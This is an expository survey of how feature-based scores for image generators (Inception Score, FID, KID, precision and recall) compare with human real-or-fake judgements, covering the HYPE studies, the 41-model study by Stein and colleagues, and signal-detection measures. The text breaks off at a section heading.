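# How well feature-based scores for generative models match human judgement, and how user studies test them

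## What the scores compute and what people are asked to judge

A generative image model learns from a collection of pictures and then produces new pictures of the same kind. Its developers have to show that these pictures improve on those of earlier models. People can judge samples, but that takes time and money, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Most papers therefore report an automatic score, usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a neural network trained for a different task and measures how far apart the two sets of outputs are. Testing whether such a score matches human judgement requires knowing both what the score computes and what question people were asked.

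### The generators and the pictures they imitate

One of the two families of generative model that appear throughout the literature is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes the idea. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A common failure is collapse, where the generator produces nearly the same image every time.

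Diffusion models are trained on real images mixed with varying amounts of noise, and learn how to change them back toward the clean image. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, describe diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models as a dominant approach for images, video and molecular structures.

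GANs and diffusion models each have a setting that usually makes their pictures cleaner but more alike. Truncation limits a GAN to the more typical part of its random inputs, and guidance pushes a diffusion model harder towards the requested class or caption.

In most comparisons with human judgement, the models imitate photographs from one or more of four datasets. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. ImageNet covers 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training images for each. FFHQ contains portraits of human faces, and LSUN-Bedroom contains photographs of bedrooms. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, used all four for the largest human study of generators up to that time. They tested 13 models on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom, with 100,000 images from each model.

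### From one image to 2,048 numbers

Most scores use Inception-v3, an image classifier from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). It was designed to assign a photograph to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, not to judge how good a picture is. Its first guess was wrong for 21.2% of images on the standard benchmark, a record low at the time.

Software resizes a generated picture of a bedroom to 299 by 299 pixels and feeds it into the Inception network, whose layers of filters reduce it to 2,048 maps of 8 by 8 cells. Each map shows how strongly each part of the picture matches one learned pattern. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) describes the remaining steps. The network averages each map over its 64 cells, which produces a list of 2,048 features with no record of where anything was in the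 picture. A linear step turns the features into class scores, and a final function turns those into 1,000 probabilities that sum to one. The features are therefore closely tied to the ImageNet classes, which matters for pictures of things that ImageNet does not name.

Repeating this for 50,000 images gives a table of about 102 million numbers, which FID reduces to a mean and a covariance. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages, one for each feature. The covariance is a 2,048 by 2,048 table whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature and whose other entries show which features rise and fall together. This table is symmetric, so it has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Both summaries describe the whole set, so a single image has no FID of its own. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) traces some apparently contradictory findings to reading FID as a measure of each sample's quality.

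### The Inception Score

The oldest of the scores stops at the class probabilities and uses no real images. Write $p(c \mid g)$ for the probability that Inception-v3 gives to class $c$ for a generated image $g$, and $p(c)$ for the average of these probabilities over the whole set. The Inception Score (IS) is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{g}\sum_{c} p(c \mid g)\,\log\frac{p(c \mid g)}{p(c)}\right).$$

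The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is large when the classifier is confident about an image and the generated images as a whole spread over many classes. If every image gets the same probabilities, the score is 1, its minimum. This happens even when a generator repeatedly makes the same flawless image of a dog. If the classifier is certain about every image and the images divide evenly among all 1,000 classes, the score is 1,000.

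Real photographs can do badly on this scale. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) scored eight GANs trained on bedrooms, along with held-out real bedroom photographs. The real photographs got 2.36, lower than all eight GANs, including one whose FID of about 293 indicated complete failure. Real bedroom photographs do not spread over the ImageNet classes, so faithful generated ones should not either.

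### The Fréchet distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, brought the real images in. Their starting point was that two distributions are the same when all their moments agree (averages, averages of squares and products, and so on upwards). For practical reasons they kept only the mean and the covariance, and treated each set of features as a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, with that mean and covariance. With $\mu_r, \Sigma_r$ for the real images and $\mu_g, \Sigma_g$ for the generated ones, the distance is

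$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two averages. The second compares the spreads and is zero when the covariances match; $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and a score of zero means that both the averages and the covariances are identical. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces the name to a distance between probability laws that Maurice Fréchet published in 1957, not his better-known distance between curves. FID applies this formula to Inception-v3 features, but the formula works with any network's features. FD-DINOv2, for instance, uses features from DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels.

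With a single feature the formula shrinks to something one can do in the head. If the spreads (standard deviations) are $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, then

$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2.$$

Suppose the real data have mean 0 and spread 1. A generator with mean 0.5 and spread 1 has the right variety but the wrong mean, and its distance is $0.5^2 + 0 = 0.25$. A generator with mean 0 and spread 0.5 has the right mean but only half the variety, and its distance is also $0 + 0.5^2 = 0.25$. Other combinations give the same distance, such as a mean of 0.3 with a spread of 0.6. A person shown samples from the first two generators might well prefer the second, since all of its output lies close to the typical real case.

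Good scores are much lower than they used to be. Heusel and colleagues' best result on CIFAR-10 was 24.8. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that on ImageNet, real validation photographs score 1.68 against the training photographs, while many recent generators have reported scores of about 1.5 or less. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the generated images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are.

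FID also depends on the number of images used. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test halves of CIFAR-10, where the true distance should be practically zero. With 10,000 images, the estimate was still about 8.1 and falling. They also built an artificial case with 2,048 features in which FID estimates from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order. So FIDs from different sample sizes are not comparable, and even equal sizes don't guarantee a correct ranking.

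### Kernel distances

The same paper proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which drops the Gaussian assumption. That assumption is plainly false for Inception-v3: its features are never negative, and typically about 2% of them are exactly zero. KID starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two feature lists. For lists $a$ and $b$ of length $d$ it uses

$$k(a,b) = \left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,a^{\top}b + 1\right)^3,$$

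where $a^{\top}b$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The distance is then

$$\mathrm{KID} = \operatorname{avg} k(r,r') + \operatorname{avg} k(g,g') - 2\operatorname{avg} k(r,g),$$

with averages over pairs of different real images, pairs of different generated images, and mixed pairs. If the two sets come from the same source, mixed pairs are as similar as the others and the terms cancel. The estimate is right on average at any sample size, so it can come out slightly below zero when the true distance is near zero.

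Cubing means that the distance takes in skewness as well as mean and covariance, but nothing of higher order. For this reason *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) warns that a low KID need not mean full coverage of the real data. With one feature, KID equals three times the squared difference in the average of $x$, plus three times that in the average of $x^2$, plus the squared difference in the average of $x^3$. Applied to Gaussian generators that all have a Fréchet distance of 0.25, it gives quite different values:

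| Generator (real data: mean 0, spread 1) | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|
| mean 0.5, spread 1 | 0.25 | 3.58 |
| mean 0, spread 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| mean 0.3, spread 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| mean 0, spread 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.69 |

The ties are gone, but the new order comes from the algebra of the cubic kernel, and no one consulted a viewer about it.

A later variant, CMMD, replaces the cubic kernel with a Gaussian one and takes its features from CLIP, a network that learned from 400 million images with text descriptions (*Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, 2025). With a Gaussian kernel, unlike the cubic one, the true distance is zero only if the two distributions of features are identical. *M3-Score* (2026) relies on this property for radiology images.

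### Precision and recall

All the scores so far fold quality and variety into one number. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, separated them. Around each real image's features they draw a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest neighbour among the real images. Together the spheres form a region $S_r$ that stands for "looks like real data". The same construction around the generated images gives $S_g$. Then, for $N$ images on each side,

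$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[g_i \in S_r], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \in S_g],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of generated images that fall near real ones. Recall is the share of real images that fall near generated ones. The original version used 50,000 images on each side and features from VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and Inception-v3 gave very similar results.

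The 2019 paper also contains a real counterpart of the one-feature example. It compares four setups of StyleGAN, a GAN trained on the FFHQ faces. One setup produced good faces with limited variety. Another kept the variety, but nearly all of its faces were of low quality. The two had almost equal FIDs, but the second had much lower precision, and the researchers doubted that any application would favour it. A third setup had clearly the best FID, although some of its faces were visibly distorted.

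Precision and recall have weaknesses too. They depend on whether the generator reaches a region, and hardly on how often. In the one-feature example, the narrow generator has lost half of the spread, but its 50,000 samples still reach far enough to keep recall above 95%. Precision and recall can also be insensitive to visible damage. In *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), measures built on such spheres barely changed as increasing noise degraded 5,000 ImageNet images.

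### What people can be asked

The simplest question to ask people is whether an image looks real. Stein and colleagues say people can supply the "ground truth" for realism, and measure it by the human error rate, the share of real and generated images that people label wrongly. Realism concerns single images, and a model could score perfectly by copying its training photographs.

Diversity is harder for people to judge because it is a property of a model's whole output, and nobody can compare 50,000 images of bedrooms with another 50,000 from memory. Researchers can show small sets side by side, but a single odd image may then determine the answer for the entire set. Stein and colleagues raise this objection to a study that asked people to compare sets for realism. Their own experiment does not test diversity.

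Preference is a third kind of judgement, and it has become common with models that generate images from text. People see two or more images for the same description and say which they like best. Their choice can depend on realism, beauty and fidelity to the text, so a viewer may prefer a painting that nobody would take for a photograph. ImageReward, one of several scores trained on such rankings, matches human rankings better than FID does, according to experiments that *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* cites. Those experiments test agreement with people's preferences, so they do not show that ImageReward is a better measure of realism or diversity.

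### Reading a correlation

Studies that compare scores with people usually take a group of models, give each a score $s$ and a human rating $h$, and report a correlation coefficient. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(h_i - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2}}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{h}$ are the averages over all models. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks (first, second, third), so it measures only how closely the two rankings agree.

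Lower FID and higher human error rates are both meant to indicate a better generator, so perfect agreement between them gives a correlation of −1. For precision or the Inception Score, where higher is better, perfect agreement gives +1. Some papers flip the sign for scores like FID so that agreement is positive.

Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can differ widely when there are few models. Suppose five models have FIDs of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 40, and people mistake their images for real ones at rates of 30, 32, 34, 36 and 0%. Lower FID is meant to indicate better images, so Pearson's coefficient of −0.96 looks like near-perfect agreement, but Spearman's is exactly 0. The Pearson result is due entirely to the fifth model, and FID ranks the other four in reverse order. Since researchers mostly want to rank good models against each other, Spearman's coefficient is closer to what they need.

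### The original evidence for IS and FID

Neither of the papers that introduced the two best-known scores reported a correlation coefficient. Salimans and colleagues offered the Inception Score as a substitute for paid annotators and wrote that it "correlates very well with human judgment". They tested this on CIFAR-10 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Shown an equal mix of real images and images from the best model, the workers correctly labelled 78.7% as real or generated. Accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score. Within one model and one dataset, then, the score picked out images that were somewhat harder to identify as generated. This doesn't show that the score ranks different models correctly, which is what people later used it for.

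To support that second claim, the paper compared the full method with five reduced versions of it. Scores ranged from 8.09 down to 3.87, compared with 11.24 for real images, and the researchers reported that, in their own opinion, the order matched the quality of the samples. They knew that human judgement was an imprecise standard, since they could label over 95% of the images correctly and found that results changed drastically once annotators got feedback on their mistakes. They also advised using the score only as a rough guide, and warned that training a model directly on it would produce images that fool the classifier. Later work did not always repeat these cautions. The 2018 thesis *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks* gives the reported correlation as its reason for running no human assessment.

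FID had even less evidence from people behind it. Heusel and colleagues said they would show that it was consistent with human judgement, but their paper describes no human raters. They damaged photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, black and white specks, and mixed-in ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. Nobody needs a survey to know that a heavily blurred face looks worse than a sharp one, but generators do not make mistakes of this kind. The ImageNet test does not concern realism, because every picture mixed in was a real photograph. Bińkowski and colleagues later repeated the tests and found that the Inception Score behaved more regularly than the original paper had shown, so even the contrast between the two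 scores may depend on details of the set-up.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still wrote in 2022, in a paper about how FID goes wrong, that it correlates reasonably well with human judgements of fidelity. The first of the three works they cited for this was the one that tested FID on images distorted with swirls and black rectangles.

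## Measuring realism with real-or-fake tests

When Salimans and colleagues asked crowd workers to tell real images from generated ones, there was no standard procedure, so each research group chose its own instructions, raters and pay. *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation; Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a fixed procedure that other developers could repeat at a known price. One version measures how long people need to see an image before they can tell whether it is real. The other gives them unlimited time and counts their mistakes.

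### The timed version of HYPE

The timed version comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. A worker on Mechanical Turk sees a countdown from three, then an image for a fraction of a second, then four distorted noise patterns, called masks, for 30 milliseconds each. The masks prevent an afterimage, so the worker can't keep studying the image after it disappears. The worker answers "real" or "fake" and immediately learns whether the answer was correct.

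The first image is shown for 500 milliseconds. After that, correct answers shorten the exposure and mistakes lengthen it, between limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Psychologists call this an adaptive staircase. It is efficient because it keeps most trials close to the person's threshold, here the shortest exposure at which they can still answer reliably. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the classic method of showing a fixed range of stimuli in random order, where many trials are so easy or so hard that they add almost no information.

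Each block has 150 images, half of them generated, and each worker completes three blocks in about an hour. The score is the average of the most frequent exposure times in the three blocks. A higher score is better because it means people needed to look longer to tell real images from generated ones.

Zhou and colleagues probably give the step sizes the wrong way round. They report 10 milliseconds up and 30 down, and expect the staircase to settle where people are right 75% of the time. If every wrong answer lengthens the exposure and every right answer shortens it, the staircase settles where the upward and downward moves cancel. With accuracy $p$, that means $30p = 10(1-p)$, so $p$ is 25%, which is worse than guessing. With the steps swapped, $10p = 30(1-p)$ and $p$ is 75%. The step sizes are worth checking before copying the procedure.

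On CelebA faces reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, workers needed to see an image for 439 milliseconds to tell StyleGAN's faces (with truncation) from real ones, and for 364 milliseconds with its predecessor, ProGAN. Two older GANs, BEGAN and WGAN-GP, both scored about 100 milliseconds, the shortest exposure allowed, so the test could not separate them. Zhou and colleagues did not use shorter exposures because web browsers cannot display images that briefly with reliable timing.

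### The untimed version of HYPE

In the much simpler untimed version, each worker sees 50 real and 50 generated images, one at a time, and the score is the human error rate. The instructions tell workers that half the images are real, because Mechanical Turk workers share information on forums. Some would have found out anyway and approached the task differently from the rest.

Workers first had to pass an entry test on another 100 images, correctly classifying at least 65% of the real ones and 65% of the fakes. The fakes came in equal numbers from several GANs so no single model had an advantage. Zhou and colleagues put the chance of passing by guessing at one in a thousand. Requiring 65% on both kinds also excludes people who call nearly everything real. But the final score then reflects the judgement of a selected group, who are presumably better than the public at spotting GAN images.

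The entry test paid $1. After that, workers earned two cents per correct label and nothing for wrong ones, which typically came to $12 an hour. Evaluating one model with 30 workers for ten minutes each cost about $60. The timed version took each worker an hour and cost about $360.

The researchers used the bootstrap to estimate how much a score might vary with different workers. They drew 30 workers at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and averaged their error rates. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Faces from StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, with truncation, scored 27.6%, with an interval of 22.9% to 32.4%. Since each worker saw a different random draw from 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, the interval also reflects chance variation in the images shown. It does not include variation from retraining the generator.

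Zhou and colleagues chose 30 workers after testing 60 more and comparing uncertainty intervals for groups of 10 to 120. The intervals began to level off at around 30, though there was no sharp boundary. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of workers, so using 120 instead of 30 would about halve the width of the interval but cost four times as much.

The timed and untimed tests ranked the six face generators in the same order, and the untimed test also separated BEGAN (10.0%) from WGAN-GP (3.8%). But the two tests are not interchangeable, because ProGAN's 64-pixel faces and StyleGAN's 1,024-pixel faces were half a millisecond apart in the timed test and had error rates of 40.3% and 27.6% in the untimed one. Perhaps large faces have flaws that people find only when they have time to look.

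The subject of the images affects human error rates at least as much as the generator does. For BigGAN, trained on ImageNet and sampled without truncation, the human error rate was 20.2% on lemons and 2.2% on baseball players. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and a figure for 64-pixel faces can't be compared with one for bedrooms.

### Testing 41 models against real images

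Stein and colleagues modelled their study on the untimed version and ran one experiment for each of their 41 generative models. At least 25 people took part in each experiment, 1,036 in all, and they gave more than 207,000 answers. Participants read that exactly half of the images were real, completed 40 practice trials, and then judged 100 real and 100 generated images in random order. They had unlimited time and saw the correct answer after each response. The median session took 15 minutes.

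The images came from a pool of 2,000 training photographs per dataset and 2,000 generated images per model. With 25 participants, an average of 1.25 people saw each generated image. That is enough to judge a model overall, but not to tell which of its images were convincing. About 13 people saw each photograph, because all models for a dataset shared the same photographs.

Doubling the number of test images per person made the estimate of each person's error rate more precise. For someone who is wrong 30% of the time, the standard error falls from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 images to 3.2 with 200. Stein and colleagues also moved from Mechanical Turk to Prolific, another recruitment site, because studies of online research had found better data there. Prolific does not allow pay that depends entirely on correct answers, so they paid participants £1.80 plus a tenth of a penny per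 correct answer. A perfect score added 20 pence, a small incentive. The researchers relied mainly on practice, citing evidence that training improves the quality of crowdsourced data more reliably than money does.

They also dropped the entry test, because its fakes came from all the models under evaluation and adding a model later would mean changing the test. They instead required fluent English and a college or university education.

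Like Zhou and colleagues, they compared each model with real images instead of with other models, partly to limit the number of experiments. This took 41 experiments, while comparing every pair of models within each of the four datasets would have taken 197. Adding a new ImageNet model would take one more experiment instead of 11. Scores against real images also have a fixed meaning, because 50% means people cannot tell the model's images from real ones, whereas a comparison between two models can show which is better but not whether either is realistic.

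People's idea of what looks real depends on the fakes they are shown, even though a model's score, as Stein and colleagues also point out, does not depend on which other models are in the study. On ImageNet, participants called 14.5% of the photographs fake when the generated half came from StyleGAN-XL, and 32.9% when it came from DiT, a diffusion model run with strong guidance. The photographs came from the same 2,000 both times. When the fakes are good, people lose the cues that made the real photographs stand out, so a test has to count real images called fake as well as fakes called real.

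### Yes/no tasks and response bias

Stein and colleagues describe each trial as a "two-alternative forced choice" (2AFC). In psychophysics, that term usually means a different task, in which a person sees two images side by side and picks one. Judging whether a single image is real is a yes/no task. Nichols and colleagues reserve "2AFC" for pairs, but they use "forced choice" for any task with preset answers.

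When exactly one image in a pair is fake, a tendency to assume images are real doesn't help people choose between them. But someone shown a single image can say "real" whenever they are unsure. Nichols and colleagues call yes/no tasks exceptionally prone to this kind of response bias, so they prefer a measure called d-prime, written $d'$, to the share of correct answers.

Let $H$ be the share of fakes that people call fake, and $F$ the share of real photographs that they call fake. Then

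$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. $d'$ measures sensitivity, or how well people separate the two kinds of image. It is zero when they call photographs fake as often as they call generated images fake, whatever that rate is. The criterion $c$ measures the bias, and with these definitions a positive value means people lean towards answering "real".

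StyleGAN on the small CelebA faces shows why both numbers are needed. People called 62.2% of the fakes real, which looks like hyperrealism, generated faces that seem more real than photographs. But they also called 60.7% of the real photographs real. So $H$ is 37.8% and $F$ is 39.3%, which gives

$$d' = z(0.378) - z(0.393) = -0.31 + 0.27 = -0.04.$$

People could not tell the two apart, and when in doubt they tended to say "real". On FFHQ the picture is different. There people called 28.4% of StyleGAN's fakes real and 26.8% of the photographs fake, so $d'$ is $0.57 + 0.62$, or about 1.2, with almost no bias. The same calculation for all six face generators gives:

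| Generator and faces | Fakes called real | Photos called fake | Human error rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated, CelebA 64 px | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| ProGAN, CelebA 64 px | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| BEGAN, CelebA 64 px | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 2.63 | −0.22 |
| WGAN-GP, CelebA 64 px | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.68 | −0.28 |
| StyleGAN, truncated, FFHQ 1,024 px | 28.4% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 1.19 | 0.02 |
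| StyleGAN, not truncated, FFHQ 1,024 px | 18.5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 1.76 | −0.02 |

These values of $d'$ come from the averages that Zhou and colleagues published. Pooling people with different biases towards answering "real" or "fake" usually makes $d'$ a little too small, so individual answers would probably give somewhat larger values. The workers' bias evidently varies with the quality of the fakes, since it ran slightly towards "fake" when the fakes were poor.

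Since half the images are real, the human error rate is partly protected against bias. If $d'$ is zero, the rate is 50% however strongly viewers lean towards one answer, because every extra mistake on fakes comes with one fewer on photographs. If $d'$ is above zero, bias raises the rate. For example, viewers with a $d'$ of 1.19 are wrong on 27.6% of the images if they have no bias, but on about 36% if they lean heavily towards "real", with a $c$ of 1, even though they can tell real from fake equally well. Someone who answers "real" every time is wrong on 50%, the same as someone facing perfect fakes.

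Bias toward answering "real" or "fake" was a small problem for Stein and colleagues. The share of "real" answers stayed between 46.7% and 55.3% for all 41 models, so adjusting for this bias would hardly change how they rank. Telling participants that half of the images were real, and correcting them after each answer, probably helped keep the bias small.

### When fakes look more real than photographs

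True hyperrealism requires a $d'$ clearly below zero, and psychologists have since found cases of this. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people 80 real FFHQ faces and 80 faces from StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN. Among 61 untrained people recruited through Prolific, $d'$ was −0.49. They also leaned towards answering "real", but the researchers could rule out this bias as the explanation because other people, shown one real and one generated face side by side and asked which was not real, were right only 42% of the time.

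Diffusion models can have the same effect. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT 96 face photographs and had it generate a matching fictional person for each. Their 110 participants were right 43% of the time, with a $d'$ of −0.50. Using a statistical model of the answers, the researchers estimated that participants had an 80% chance of calling a generated face real and a 62% chance of calling a photograph real. On the small CelebA faces, those two rates had been nearly equal.

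Gray and colleagues picked front-facing faces with no hats or glasses, and Kramer and colleagues adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of each generated image to match its photograph. Their figures therefore show what a generator can do with some help, and are not scores for StyleGAN3 or ChatGPT themselves. Ranking generators requires images that represent their typical output. Zhou and colleagues drew images at random, including failures, as did Stein and colleagues.

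Not all newer generators are harder to spot. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 participants faces generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for only 2.75 seconds each. Participants were right 65% of the time ($d'$ = 0.85). They called about 74% of the photographs real, but only 43% of the generated faces. As in the other two studies, participants were biased towards answering "real", which the researchers connect with a general tendency to assume things are authentic until something arouses suspicion.

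### Whether to tell people the right answer

Much of the disagreement between studies could come from how they prepare their participants. Salimans and colleagues noticed that feedback made annotators better at finding flaws, which led to "a more pessimistic quality assessment". Since then some researchers have given feedback and others have avoided it, often without saying why.

Stein and colleagues defend giving participants feedback because they want the most accurate judgements people are capable of, which requires knowing what to look for. One objection is that participants improve during the test, so later answers measure something different from earlier ones. Stein and colleagues reply that most of the learning happens in the practice trials, that people also learn without feedback by seeing more images, and that the comparison between models stays fair because everyone has the same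 chance to learn. In preliminary experiments, error rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the test.

Practice also teaches people what the real images look like. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and look blurry, so a newcomer could easily mistake a real one for a poor fake. Salimans and colleagues suspected that unfamiliarity with the real images was one reason their workers did much worse than they did themselves. Stein and colleagues criticise another group for asking people whether images were "photo-realistic" without training the participants or showing them the training set, which left each person to decide what the word meant.

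In the study by Gray and colleagues, a new group of participants did better than the untrained group after about five minutes of training. They saw six generated faces with their flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then did ten trials with feedback. Their $d'$ was −0.07, compared with −0.49 for the untrained group, and they no longer leaned towards answering "real". The gain can't be credited to feedback alone, because the training also included the marked examples. Earlier studies that Gray and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, training plus feedback throughout raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, while in another, three kinds of training without trial-by-trial feedback made no significant difference.

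For ranking generators, the case for giving participants feedback is stronger than the case against it, because feedback favours models whose images still fool people who have learned what to look for, and it seems to reduce bias. For estimating how many people a fake profile picture would deceive, a test without feedback is more realistic. Even so, it probably underestimates that number, as Ivory and colleagues note, because participants know to expect fakes. Error rates from tests with and without feedback should not be combined in one ranking.

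Viewers also differ in how well they detect fakes. Gray and colleagues gave the same five-minute training to super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, who reached a $d'$ of 0.74. They could detect fake faces that most people could not tell from photographs.

### What a real-or-fake test leaves out

A model can raise its human error rate by giving up variety. Truncation raised StyleGAN's error rate from 19.0% to 27.6% on FFHQ. Stronger guidance raised DiT's from 28.6% to 33.0% on ImageNet and visibly reduced the variety within each class. Participants would notice a complete collapse, because the same face would appear 50 times and feedback would soon reveal that it was fake. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their score may capture diversity to that extent. But participants who saw 100 random pictures from a bedroom generator would not notice that it never produced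 a bunk bed.

Real-or-fake tests also don't measure preference, which can conflict with realism. In the study by Ivory and colleagues, participants who relied more on skin smoothness were better at telling real faces from generated ones. Nichols and colleagues describe skin smoothing as one way to retouch portraits to make them more attractive. Smooth skin may therefore make a face easier to recognize as generated and also make people like it more.

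Finally, real-or-fake tests become less useful as generators improve, because they cannot measure further progress towards the real images once people are guessing. In one check during StyleGAN's training, Zhou and colleagues measured error rates of 29.5% after 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), 45.9% after 9,000 and 50.3% after 25,000, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

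CIFAR-10 came closest to this limit among the datasets that Stein and colleagues used. Its two best models, both diffusion models, had error rates of 43.7% and 43.6%, with standard errors of about one point, and the next four had rates between 38.7% and 40.0%. The order within each group is mostly chance, so these results are weak evidence of whether FID ranks good generators correctly. Asking people to compare two models' images directly may still show which is better. The highest error rates on the other three datasets were further from the limit, at 38.7% for bedrooms, 33.0% for ImageNet and 29.9% for FFHQ faces.

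## How closely Inception-based scores follow human ratings of realism

Zhou and colleagues used their repeatable measure of realism to check FID. Across the six face generators in their main experiment, the rank correlation between FID and the human scores was −0.029, where −1 would have been perfect agreement. This is as close to zero as a rank correlation can get with six models and no ties.

Results from later studies range from near-perfect agreement between these scores and human ratings to a slight reversal. Much of the difference comes from which models the studies compared, and some from how they questioned people.

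### One entry behind the 2019 result

The six generators, from the most to the least realistic according to people, were:

| Generator and faces | Human error rate | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated, CelebA 64 px | 50.7% | 131.7 | 0.005 |
| ProGAN, CelebA 64 px | 40.3% | 2.5 | 0.001 |
| StyleGAN, truncated, FFHQ 1,024 px | 27.6% | 13.8 | 0.007 |
| StyleGAN, not truncated, FFHQ 1,024 px | 19.0% | 4.4 | 0.001 |
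| BEGAN, CelebA 64 px | 10.0% | 67.7 | 0.056 |
| WGAN-GP, CelebA 64 px | 3.8% | 43.6 | 0.046 |

StyleGAN on CelebA, in the first row, has the best human score and the worst FID. The rank agreement between the two measures is the Spearman coefficient when both rankings run from best to worst, so identical rankings give +1. It is 0.03 for all six models and 0.8 for the five that remain without StyleGAN on CelebA. The present author calculated these and the other rank agreements below from the published tables. Five models are very few, and two unrelated rankings of five would give a value at least as far from zero as 0.8 about 13% of the time. But the claim that FID is unrelated to human ratings rests on the result for that one model.

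That number may also be wrong, because KID uses the same Inception-v3 features as FID and the two usually move together, but StyleGAN's FID on CelebA is about twice BEGAN's while its KID is less than a tenth of BEGAN's. With KID instead of FID, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of −0.609 over the same six models, which is moderate agreement but not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The KID values also need some caution, because the paper's CIFAR-10 table repeats the KID and precision columns of its CelebA table exactly. ProGAN's KID of 0.001 fits its CelebA FID of 2.5 much better than its CIFAR-10 FID of 53.2, so the error is probably in the CIFAR-10 table.

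The two FFHQ rows show a more solid disagreement between FID and human ratings. Truncation made StyleGAN's faces more convincing but raised the FID from 4.4 to 13.8. This rise is unsurprising because FID measures variety as well as realism, and truncation reduces variety. Still, choosing the lower FID would have meant choosing the less realistic faces.

Zhou and colleagues also compared FID and KID with human error rates on five ImageNet classes, using an older GAN called SN-GAN and BigGAN with and without truncation. Across all 15 combinations of generator and class, the correlation with the error rate was −0.282 for FID and −0.377 for KID. These correlations mix differences between generators with differences between classes, and FID values for different classes are not on the same scale. Lemons and baseball players, for example, had similar FIDs (88 to 118 and 77 to 106), but error rates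 were 12% to 20% for lemons and only 2% to 3% for baseball players. When generators are compared only within a class, as a developer would do, the one with the lower FID is also the one people found more realistic in 11 of 15 pairs. In three of the other four pairs, the error rates differ by less than one percentage point.

For four GANs on CIFAR-10, the text of the 2019 study gives a correlation of +0.6 for FID, which would mean that worse scores went with better images, but its table gives −0.8. The text seems to have swapped the results for FID and precision. Judged by its tables, the study is much weaker evidence against FID than its headline figure suggests.

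### Pairs that FID gets wrong

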